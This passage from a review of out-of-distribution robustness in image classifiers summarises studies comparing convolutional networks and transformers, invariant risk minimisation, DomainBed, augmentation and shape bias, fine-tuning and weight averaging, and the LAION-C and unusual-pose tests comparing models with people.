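The matched experiments cover a few designs trained on ImageNet. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto and colleagues compared 13 networks trained first on the larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one. They deliberately kept each network's own training recipe because they thought a shared recipe could hold back either the convolutional networks or the transformers. They thought this had happened to DeiT-S in Bai and colleagues' 100-pass experiment. Their comparison therefore tests what each design can achieve with a recipe developed for it, but doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

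| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-152, four times the usual width | convolutional | 936 | 78.2 | 30.8 | 47.6 | 35.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 88 | 85.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | convolutional | 348 | 86.6 | 61.1 | 66.0 | 52.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 86 | 78.0 | 24.2 | 43.2 | 18.2 |
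| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 304 | 84.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 87 | 84.7 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Swin-L | transformer | 195 | 85.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 48.9 |

ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of parameters. On ImageNet-A, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the transformer Swin-B differ by 2.9 points, while Swin-B and ViT-B/16, both transformers, differ by 25.5. ConvNeXt-B also beats the BiT network by 21.8 points with less than a tenth of its parameters. Training recipes and ordinary accuracy explain part of these differences, but whether a network is a transformer or convolutional predicts very little here.

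The ranking also depended on which cue the test removed. When the group replaced a picture's background with one from a different category rather than the same category, ConvNeXt-XL lost 2.9 points, ViT-L/16 lost 4.0 and Swin-L lost 4.5. On cue-conflict pictures, ViT-L/16's answer matched the shape 47.2% of the time, compared with 37.0% for ConvNeXt-XL and 30.1% for Swin-L.

Transformers also learned shortcuts, despite using attention. Pinto and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to small photographs, so that during training either half was enough to predict the label. When they then randomised the photographs, all 13 networks were still at least 95.7% accurate. When they randomised the digits instead, accuracy was between 48.1% and 52.8%, about the same as guessing. The networks had therefore learned to use the digit and largely ignored the photograph.

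The same researchers, Pinto, Torr and Dokania, had already argued for studying how training and design interact. In *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), they reported that convolutional networks were competitive with transformers in some cases when both had similar pre-training and fine-tuning.

Rahman and Lee (2023) extended the comparison to 58 models in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* and also found that the ranking depended on the training setup and the type of shift. On ImageNet-A, the best transformer scored 43.1% and the best convolutional network 35.8%. On sketches, the best transformer scored 40.1% and the best convolutional network 40.3%. Sequencer, which replaces attention with recurrent units that pass information between patches, scored 35.4% on ImageNet-A and 35.9% on sketches, better than many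 models of either type.

Rahman and Lee describe their training setup as unified, but they trained only a few of the models themselves and used published weights for the rest. Some scores also look like the result of technical faults. MobileViT, for instance, had 78.4% ordinary accuracy but scored 0.11% on sketches, where random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The study is therefore useful for showing how widely published models vary, but it can't establish what causes the variation.

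The controlled experiments provide better evidence about causes. They suggest that particular design choices, such as patch size and the number of activation layers, affect out-of-distribution generalisation when the training data stays the same. Transformers and convolutional networks also increasingly share these features. ConvNeXt adopts much of the transformer's design without its attention, while Swin restricts attention to small windows, which makes it more like a convolutional network. Comparing the two families as groups is therefore too coarse to show which designs help.

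## Training objectives, augmentation and robustness algorithms

Besides changing the data and architecture, researchers have tried algorithms designed to ignore unreliable cues, training objectives that need no labels, stronger augmentation, and gentler ways of adapting a trained network to a new task. In controlled tests, some of these had almost no effect on robustness, while others mattered more than a tenfold increase in photographs. If data and architecture explain robustness best, such changes should matter little as long as the photographs and the network stay the same.

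### Invariant risk minimisation

Domain generalisation means learning from several sources of data, called domains or environments, and then making correct predictions in a new one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential algorithm for this problem, usually called IRM. In its example, a network has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so the network can use grass as a shortcut. But suppose grass appears behind 80% of the cows photographed in one country and 90% in another. The link between grass and cows then varies from place to place, whereas a cow's shape identifies it equally well everywhere. Ordinary training shuffles all the photographs together, which discards the information about which country each came from. IRM keeps the environments separate and searches for cues that have the same relationship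 to the label in all of them.

The algorithm treats a network as two parts, a representation Φ that turns a picture into features and a classifier *w* that turns the features into an answer. If *R^e* is the average loss in environment *e*, the aim is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible choice in every environment at once. Checking it exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step, so the group replaced it with a penalty:

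$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Here Φ produces the final score, *w* is a multiplier fixed at 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero only if neither raising nor lowering the multiplier slightly would reduce the loss in that environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the algorithm on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The network has to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. If the network relies on colour, the ideal score (the log-odds of the label) is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 in the second. No single multiplier suits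 both, so the penalty is positive. The penalty can fall to zero if the network relies on shape, because the ideal score is then ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 in both environments.

Plain training, which minimises the average loss over the pooled examples, gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only greyscale digits, and so could not use colour, scored 73.0% in the test environment.

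The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests, because it covers only linear models and needs more environments as the representation grows, although two were enough for the digits. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a non-linear classifier can almost satisfy the penalty and still, on test data far from the training environments, behave like one trained without it.

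### Plain training in DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of algorithms for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight domain generalisation algorithms under the same conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets, each with several domains, such as the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tried 20 randomly chosen combinations of settings for every algorithm. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

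Choosing among the 20 settings is difficult because someone who faces an unknown domain has no examples from it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried several rules. One picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, and another picks those with the best accuracy in the test domain. They did not consider the second rule a valid way to compare algorithms, but it shows what an algorithm could achieve with ideal tuning. The table gives accuracies in percent for plain training and four of the special algorithms.

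| Algorithm | All datasets, tuned on training domains | All datasets, tuned on test domain | Colored MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| CORAL (matches the mean and covariance of features across domains) | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD (matches the whole distribution of features) | 66.8 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
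| Group DRO (gives more weight to domains with larger errors) | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Plain training also beat the best published results for special algorithms on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to their larger network (a ResNet-50, where most earlier work on PACS had used a ResNet-18), stronger augmentation and careful tuning. The comparison shows that part of the apparent progress in earlier papers came from weak baselines, but it does not refute those papers, because some of the special algorithms might also improve with the same changes.

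The Colored MNIST columns show why IRM's early success did not carry over. IRM beat plain training by almost 12 points when settings were tuned on the test domain, but this advantage disappeared when they were tuned on the training domains. When the domain with reversed colours is left out, colour predicts the label correctly for 80% or 90% of the examples in each training domain, while the digit's shape does so for only 75%. Choosing settings by training-domain accuracy therefore selects networks that rely on colour, the cue IRM is meant to remove.

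Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain changes how a cue relates to the label; the others mainly change how the pictures look. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that special algorithms add little when style or location changes, but weaker evidence about whether they help when a shortcut reverses. On a test with a reversed correlation, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 21.1% accuracy for plain training and between 20.3% and 27.6% for 13 special algorithms. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, so a suitable algorithm may help a great deal, although this result comes from the method's developers.

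Other work has found that tuning and chance account for many of the reported differences. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) attributes much of the variation between algorithms in DomainBed to the complexity of the models that tuning happened to produce. Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, applied significance tests to algorithms designed to reduce texture bias and found that some had no significant effect. Researchers have continued to develop IRM, for instance in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), which also describes a way to learn invariant features without knowing which environment each example came from. That would remove one practical obstacle, since most image collections do not label the environment.

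### Augmentation compared with objectives and architectures

Augmentation changes a network's training images but not its training objective. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) compared the effects of augmentation, objectives and architectures, using shape bias as the main measure.

They first checked whether convolutional networks find texture easier to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on pictures in which the two cues conflicted, asking for the shape in one version of the task and the texture in the other. One set of pictures showed large letters made of copies of a small letter, so the cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Something about training on ImageNet must therefore favour texture.

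One cause was a standard augmentation, random cropping. Programs that train ImageNet networks usually cut out a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. Such a crop may show a patch of fur but no outline. Training on centre crops instead raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. The group then returned to random crops and added augmentations that resemble variation in everyday vision. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and all values are percentages.

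| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketches | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 9.9 |
| Blur added | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| Noise added | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Augmentations applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
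| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 |

The final network chose shape more often than texture without training on stylised pictures, but its shape bias was still far below the 95.9% that people showed in the original cue-conflict experiment. Its accuracy on sketches rose by at most 8.5 points, 5.7 of which came from colour distortion alone. The last two changes raised shape bias by 13.5 points but slightly lowered accuracy on sketches. As with the adversarially trained networks of 2021, a stronger preference for shape did not by itself make the network more robust.

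Changes of objective had smaller effects. ResNet-50s trained with four self-supervised objectives had shape biases between 14.4% and 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for the supervised network. SimCLR had the highest, but a supervised network trained with SimCLR's augmentations reached 40.4%. This agrees with the 2021 comparison, in which the same control removed SimCLR's advantage on noisy pictures. The other objectives had no such control. One of them, which trains a network to detect how far a picture has been rotated, raised AlexNet's shape bias from 29.8% to 47.0%, so an objective can affect which cues a network prefers. It also reduced AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy by 12 points.

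Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of architecture by replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which lowered its shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. Shape bias ranged from 14.9% to 36.7% across three networks designed to resemble the visual system. These results concern whether a network favours shape or texture, but architecture did affect accuracy on stylised pictures in the recipe-matched experiments.

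### Four hypotheses on new datasets

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, measured OOD accuracy directly and tested four proposed ways to improve it: larger networks, self-attention, varied augmentation, and pre-training on more data. They also introduced DeepAugment, an augmentation that passes each training picture through a network that normally compresses or sharpens images, but with its weights and internal signals randomly altered. The output shows the same object with unusual distortions. They combined DeepAugment with AugMix, which mixes simple operations such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours.

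"The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced several test sets, including ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions that later studies of web-trained models also used. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Network | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 |
| Pre-trained on the larger ImageNet | 93.0 | 37.2 |
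| With a self-attention module | 93.0 | 36.8 |
| Adversarially trained | 74.9 | 31.4 |
| With speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 |
| With style transfer | 91.1 | 41.5 |
| With AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 |
| ResNet-152, standard training | 93.2 | 41.3 |

Training on about ten times as many labelled photographs raised accuracy by 1.1 points, whereas the best augmentation raised it by 10.7. The extra data probably helped so little because ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only, so the larger version contained few drawings or paintings. By contrast, pre-training on a billion Instagram pictures raised the accuracy of a larger network from 42.5% to 75.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that Instagram contains many renditions and that they could not tell whether the test was still a real distribution shift for this network. The experiments that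 removed renditions from LAION later supported their suspicion.

Results differed on the other datasets. All four approaches helped on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, as they did with artificial corruptions. This gives some reassurance that tests with artificial blur are informative about real blur. The researchers also trained networks to identify types of business from Google Street View pictures taken in North America. The error rate rose from 27.2% on similar pictures to 56.7% on French shopfronts. AugMix reduced the error on French shopfronts only to 55.4%, and the other augmentations increased it. The researchers could keep the Street View pictures for only 30 days, so they did not test the other three approaches on them.

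A fourth dataset varied the size, visibility, viewpoint and zoom of clothes in photographs. These shifts lowered the standard network's score, a measure of how well it ranks the correct labels, from 77.6 to 55.1. No approach raised the score on shifted photographs above 58.3, and most of the gains matched improvements on ordinary pictures. Augmentation that scrambles colour and texture can stop a network from depending on them, but it can't supply pictures of French shops or front views of coats. No approach helped on every dataset, so any ranking of approaches depends on which shifts a study includes.

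### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Many users adapt a broadly trained network to their own task. In full fine-tuning, they continue training all its parameters on the new examples, while in linear probing they train only a new last layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning was more accurate on ordinary test data (85.1% compared with 82.9%) but less accurate under shift (59.3% compared with 66.2%). The gap was about 18 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which other studies of web-trained models also used. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 27.8% on ImageNet-A, compared with 70.6% and 45.7% for linear probing.

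A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the correct output is *x₁* + *x₂*, and pre-training has found the ideal feature, *b₁x₁* + *b₂x₂* with *b₁* = *b₂* = 1. A new last layer multiplies this feature by *v*, which starts at 0.2. In every new training example, *x₂* is zero.

Linear probing changes only *v*, which rises to 1 and makes the output correct everywhere. Fine-tuning changes *v* and *b₁* together and stops once their product is 1. With very small steps, this happens at about *v* = 0.79 and *b₁* = 1.26. *b₂* stays at 1 because *x₂* is 0 in every training example. For a test case with *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 1, the output is therefore 0.79 instead of 1. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, because training changes the features only in the directions that the new examples cover.

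The example also suggests doing linear probing before fine-tuning. *v* is then already 1 when fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left to distort the features. On the ten real shifts, this two-step procedure gave the best averages, 85.7% on ordinary data and 68.9% under shift. It also changed the features of a ResNet-50 less than a tenth as much as direct fine-tuning did. Stopping fine-tuning early was less effective, averaging 61.3% compared with 67.1% for linear probing alone, even when the group used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point.

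The effect depends on good features and a large shift. On ImageNetV2 and a replication of CIFAR-10, which closely resemble the training data, direct fine-tuning beat linear probing. The proof covers only linear networks, and the direct evidence for uneven distortion is modest. In one experiment, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary pictures about 13% further than those of shifted ones.

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a remedy that works after fine-tuning, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). A zero-shot model is one, such as CLIP, that can perform a task without training on examples of it. If θ₀ stands for its parameters and θ₁ for the parameters after fine-tuning, the new model has the parameters

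$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

With α = 0.5, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. Averaging all the layers of two networks usually produces a network no better than an untrained one. It works here because the second network was fine-tuned from the first, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. The averaged model was more accurate under distribution shift than the fine-tuned one and stayed highly accurate on the original task. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to preserve the variety of answers that language models lose as fine-tuning continues.

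Averaging a fine-tuned model's parameters with the original model's does not always work. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) notes that a different fine-tuning method may move the parameters out of the region where averaging works. The original model must also have some robustness to recover. On Camelyon17's tissue images, CLIP without fine-tuning does little better than guessing, which gives about 50%. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists its ordinary accuracy as 50.5% and its OOD accuracy as 51.6%.

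These results show that the training procedure can change OOD accuracy by 18 points with the same network and images. But the best procedures preserve what the network learned from its earlier, broader data. In the surveys of trained models, many of the networks trained on larger datasets had then been fine-tuned on standard ImageNet, so their scores on artworks and sketches may understate what they had learned from the larger datasets.

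### Whether augmentation counts as data

Hermann and colleagues treat augmentation as a change to the statistics of the training data, and conclude that people and ImageNet-trained networks may differ mainly because they learn from different data. Arjovsky and colleagues group augmentation with convolution, as a way to build in an invariance the designer already knows about. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as "feature removal", because a network trained on images of the same dog in many colours learns not to use colour.

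The learning-theory bound is compatible with both views, because altered copies increase coverage and also restrict what the network is likely to learn. The extra information comes from a person rather than from new photographs, because somebody has to know that changing the colours leaves the label correct. This is true when the task is to recognise dogs, but not when it is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

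Whether augmentation counts as a training method or as data affects the claim that data explains robustness better than training methods do. If it is a method, the ImageNet-R result is a clear counterexample, since DeepAugment and AugMix helped almost ten times as much as the additional photographs. If it is data, the same result supports the claim, but only for data composition. In either case, the number of photographs is not the main cause of the improvement. The clearest description of augmentation is a method that changes data composition without increasing dataset size.

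By that description, SimCLR's robustness comes largely from data composition, as does much of the robustness that careful fine-tuning preserves. When researchers controlled for augmentation and tuning, removing labels and applying special domain-generalisation algorithms each had little effect. CLIP's captions and contrastive loss also added little effective robustness.

Most of these controlled tests were small by current standards. IRM's best result comes from handwritten digits, DomainBed used networks no larger than a ResNet-50, and the augmentation experiments used ImageNet photographs. Only the fine-tuning studies examined web-trained models in any detail. Augmentation may add less to a web-scale dataset because its pictures already vary widely in colour, sharpness and style. An algorithm that suppresses shortcuts could still be useful if the same shortcut appears throughout the dataset.

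## Tests designed to be new to web-trained models

The noisy and blurred pictures in ImageNet-C were new to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but web collections contain many similar pictures, so a web-trained model's high score may only reflect having trained on pictures like those in the test. Retraining a model without those pictures can show how much they contributed to its score, but this is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it for a model whose training data is private. Researchers can instead build test pictures that the web is unlikely to contain.

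### Six artificial distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the public LAION collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. They then designed six distortions strange enough to be rare online:

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of a photograph with another picture of similar average colour.
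- Glitch shifts random regions sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short strokes, each with the average colour of its area.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard divides the picture into 14 by 14 cells and alternately brightens and darkens them.

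The group applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and fruit, which gave 131,040 test pictures. They set the strengths so that accuracy would fall gradually from nearly perfect to chance. At the highest strength, either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could do no better than guess.

To check that the new pictures were further from web data than ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet distance. A CLIP model turns every picture into a list of features, and the method treats each collection as a bell-shaped cloud of points in the space of those features. It then compares the centres and spreads of two clouds. With only one feature, the distance would be

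$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2,$$

where μ is the average of the feature in each collection and σ its standard deviation. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This shows that the new pictures are less typical of the web, but not that they are absent from it. If one picture in a thousand were a mosaic, the distance would hardly change, but a collection of two billion images would contain two million mosaics. Photo mosaics and glitch effects are established styles, and Li and colleagues modelled their glitch distortion on a public program for making glitched pictures.

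They also treated difficulty as a sign of novelty. Models all had similarly high accuracy on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their accuracy varied widely on LAION-C. A test can be hard without being new, though, if the distortion destroys the information in the picture. The group therefore took a large vision transformer trained on two billion LAION images and trained it further on about 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Most pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify the object, at least for a network. The large gains are also good evidence that the original training had not covered these distortions well, because a model that had already learned them would have improved less.

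### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students each classified 600 of the pictures, for 11,400 trials in all. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, over twelve times as long as in the 2021 comparison, and then had two seconds to choose a category. The practice trials used other distortions, so that the students could not get used to the test distortions beforehand. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and gave 48,000 of the pictures to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that accept both text and images. The table shows accuracies in percent, averaged over the five strengths.

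| Observer | Mosaic | Glitch | Vertical lines | Stickers | Shapes | Checkerboard | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (transformer) | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L (transformer) | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 40.6 | 76.4 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| ViT-L, from OpenAI's CLIP | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 22.4 | 55.4 | 98.6 | 57.8 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (convolutional) | 53.0 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 20.8 | 52.2 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
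| ViT-B/16, larger ImageNet | 46.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 17.6 | 42.4 | 71.4 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32, two billion LAION images | 36.8 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 19.2 | 37.6 | 54.0 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50, standard ImageNet | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
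| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, the best model and the best person scored within five points of each other. On the other three distortions, the best model led by 18 to 41 points. People beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

Dataset size alone does not explain the models' scores. A ViT-B/16 trained on the larger ImageNet's 14 million images was almost 11 points more accurate than a ViT-B/32 first trained on two billion web images. The ViT-B/32 divides images into larger patches, which may have lowered its accuracy more than the extra data raised it. As in the earlier surveys, the other models differ in too many ways to infer a cause from their ranking.

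Li and colleagues suggest that some models, such as the EVA networks, recognise partly covered objects well because they were trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. That task resembles recognising a dog behind stickers. If so, the test was not entirely new to these models. But BEiT-v2, also trained this way, scored 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so this kind of training does not help with every kind of obstruction.

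### Whether models now surpass people

Li and colleagues describe the results as a "paradigm shift", from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming the best people. The accuracies support that claim for the distortions tested, but the comparison favours the models in several ways.

The comparison is between the best of dozens of models and the best of very few people. Each participant did ten blocks of pictures, and every five blocks used a single distortion, so each person apparently saw only two of the six distortions. About six people therefore saw each distortion, and the 55.2% in the table combines the best performers from different groups. The average human score, 47.0%, is a more stable reference. Nine of the 18 models with published scores beat that average, and on the checkerboard even GPT-4o scored 17 points higher than the best person. Using the best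 performers therefore exaggerates the models' lead but does not account for all of it.

Only the distortions are new. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, and all 58 vision models whose training Li and colleagues describe had learned ImageNet's categories from labelled photographs collected in the same way. A model that recognises a dog behind a checkerboard has therefore extrapolated to a new kind of distortion, but not to a new kind of dog or way of photographing one.

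Some of the models' correct answers may also come from the background. At the highest strength, the shapes cover 93% of the object on average and the stickers 92%, yet some models still name the object correctly. Li and colleagues think these models use whatever remains visible around it. Open water, for example, makes "boat" a sensible guess, but this shortcut would fail for a boat in a garage.

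The overall score depends on which distortions the designers chose. They deliberately included some that are hard for people, whereas much earlier work concentrated on conditions in which people excel. With three more distortions like the mosaic and none like the checkerboard, the best person and the best model would have scored about the same. The results are strong evidence that large models can extrapolate to some unfamiliar distortions at least as well as people can, but much weaker evidence about object recognition in general.

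### Objects in unusual poses

Most of the distortions in these tests change a picture's surface but leave the object in its usual orientation. Turning an object changes its outline, and a chair seen from below may share few features with the same chair seen from the front. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested recognition of turned objects using three-dimensional computer models of 51 objects, rendered without a background. Observers chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

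The group used Noisy Student, the most accurate model in the 2021 comparison, to select the poses. They rendered 180 random rotations of every object and chose 51 unusual poses that Noisy Student recognised and 45 that it did not. The wrong name offered with each picture was one that Noisy Student was likely to choose by mistake. They then tested five other vision networks, seven vision-language models and 24 people. Half the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, with a mask after each picture. Everyone later repeated the task without a time limit. The table gives accuracies in percent.

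| Observer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP (similar to CLIP) | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4, vision preview | 100 | 79.7 |
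| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

The artificial look of the pictures does not explain the networks' failures, because all five scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were turned by only ten degrees. Even SWAG, the best of the five, fell from 100% to 70.1%, despite being trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. People mostly photograph objects the right way up, so this result fits the experiments in which more photographs of the same kind added little robustness. Augmentation is also of limited use, because a program can rotate a flat photograph but cannot show the side of the object that the camera missed. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) concludes that training would need a very large number of new pictures.

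Because a network had selected the poses, the test was harder for networks than a random set would be. Noisy Student had misclassified nearly half the unusual poses, compared with about 14.5% of random ones. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses it had recognised and 54.2% on those it had misclassified. Weighted by the rates for random poses, their average would be roughly 0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2 ≈ 76%, which is nine points above the published average but still far below people's accuracy.

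Viewing time matters for every comparison that limits people to a glance, including the one from 2021. Cutting it to 150 milliseconds did not affect people's accuracy on upright objects but lowered their accuracy on rotated ones by more than ten points. At 40 milliseconds they did about as badly as the networks. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the extra time lets the brain gather more evidence, or lets later stages of visual processing influence earlier ones. Eye movements are a less likely explanation for the early gain, because people had already improved greatly by 150 milliseconds.

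However, the five networks shared many mistakes with one another but few with people under time pressure. All five took a stretcher for a matchstick, presumably because its legs look like matches, while most people identified it correctly even at 40 milliseconds. People had trouble with a jellyfish whose outline resembled a lampshade, but the networks recognised it, perhaps by its surface pattern. Some of the agreement among networks may come from the design of the test, because a name that misled Noisy Student would probably mislead other networks trained on ImageNet.

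Gemini's near-human scores show that a model can do well on this test, but we cannot tell from them how it does so. Ollikka and colleagues point out that vision-language models receive the two names together with the picture, so they might re-examine the picture with each name in mind, as people can. Gemini's training data might also have contained more objects in unusual poses, but outsiders cannot check this.

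### Later tests with photographs, rotations and rare concepts

Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, found that viewing time had a similar effect with real photographs from ObjectNet. People choosing among ten categories were right on 86% of the pictures after 50 milliseconds and 92% after 200. The best model, a vision-language model called CoCa, was more accurate than people were after 50 milliseconds and about as accurate as they were after 200.

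In Kul and Wills's second experiment, people typed the object's name without a list of options, while the models chose from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CoCa named 70% of the objects in full photographs. People named 71% after seeing them for 50 milliseconds and 94% with unlimited time. CoCa therefore roughly matched people or trailed them by 24 points, depending on how long they could look. This time the choice of photographs favoured people, because Kul and Wills kept only those that eight volunteers had all named the same way. They did not test any of the general-purpose models that people now use for such tasks.

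More recent models still have trouble judging how far an object has rotated. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine open vision-language models on pairs of pictures. The models correctly detected whether an object had turned in 84.2% of cases. When they had to judge how far it had turned, their accuracy was 37.1% on one task and 39.2% on another, where guessing would give 33.3%. People scored 93.3% and 88.9%. Proprietary models did better than the open ones but showed the same pattern. These results make it less likely that models such as Gemini recognise objects in unusual poses by mentally turning them upright. They do not contradict Gemini's success with those poses, because a model might name a rotated object correctly without being able to estimate the angle.

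Another approach is to make the concepts new as well as the pictures. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, collected images for 560 phrases, including fictional things, culturally specific objects and concepts that have changed over time. They used a CLIP model to remove images close to common categories, which left 30,752. They then selected a harder set of 14,285 that the same model matched poorly with their phrases.

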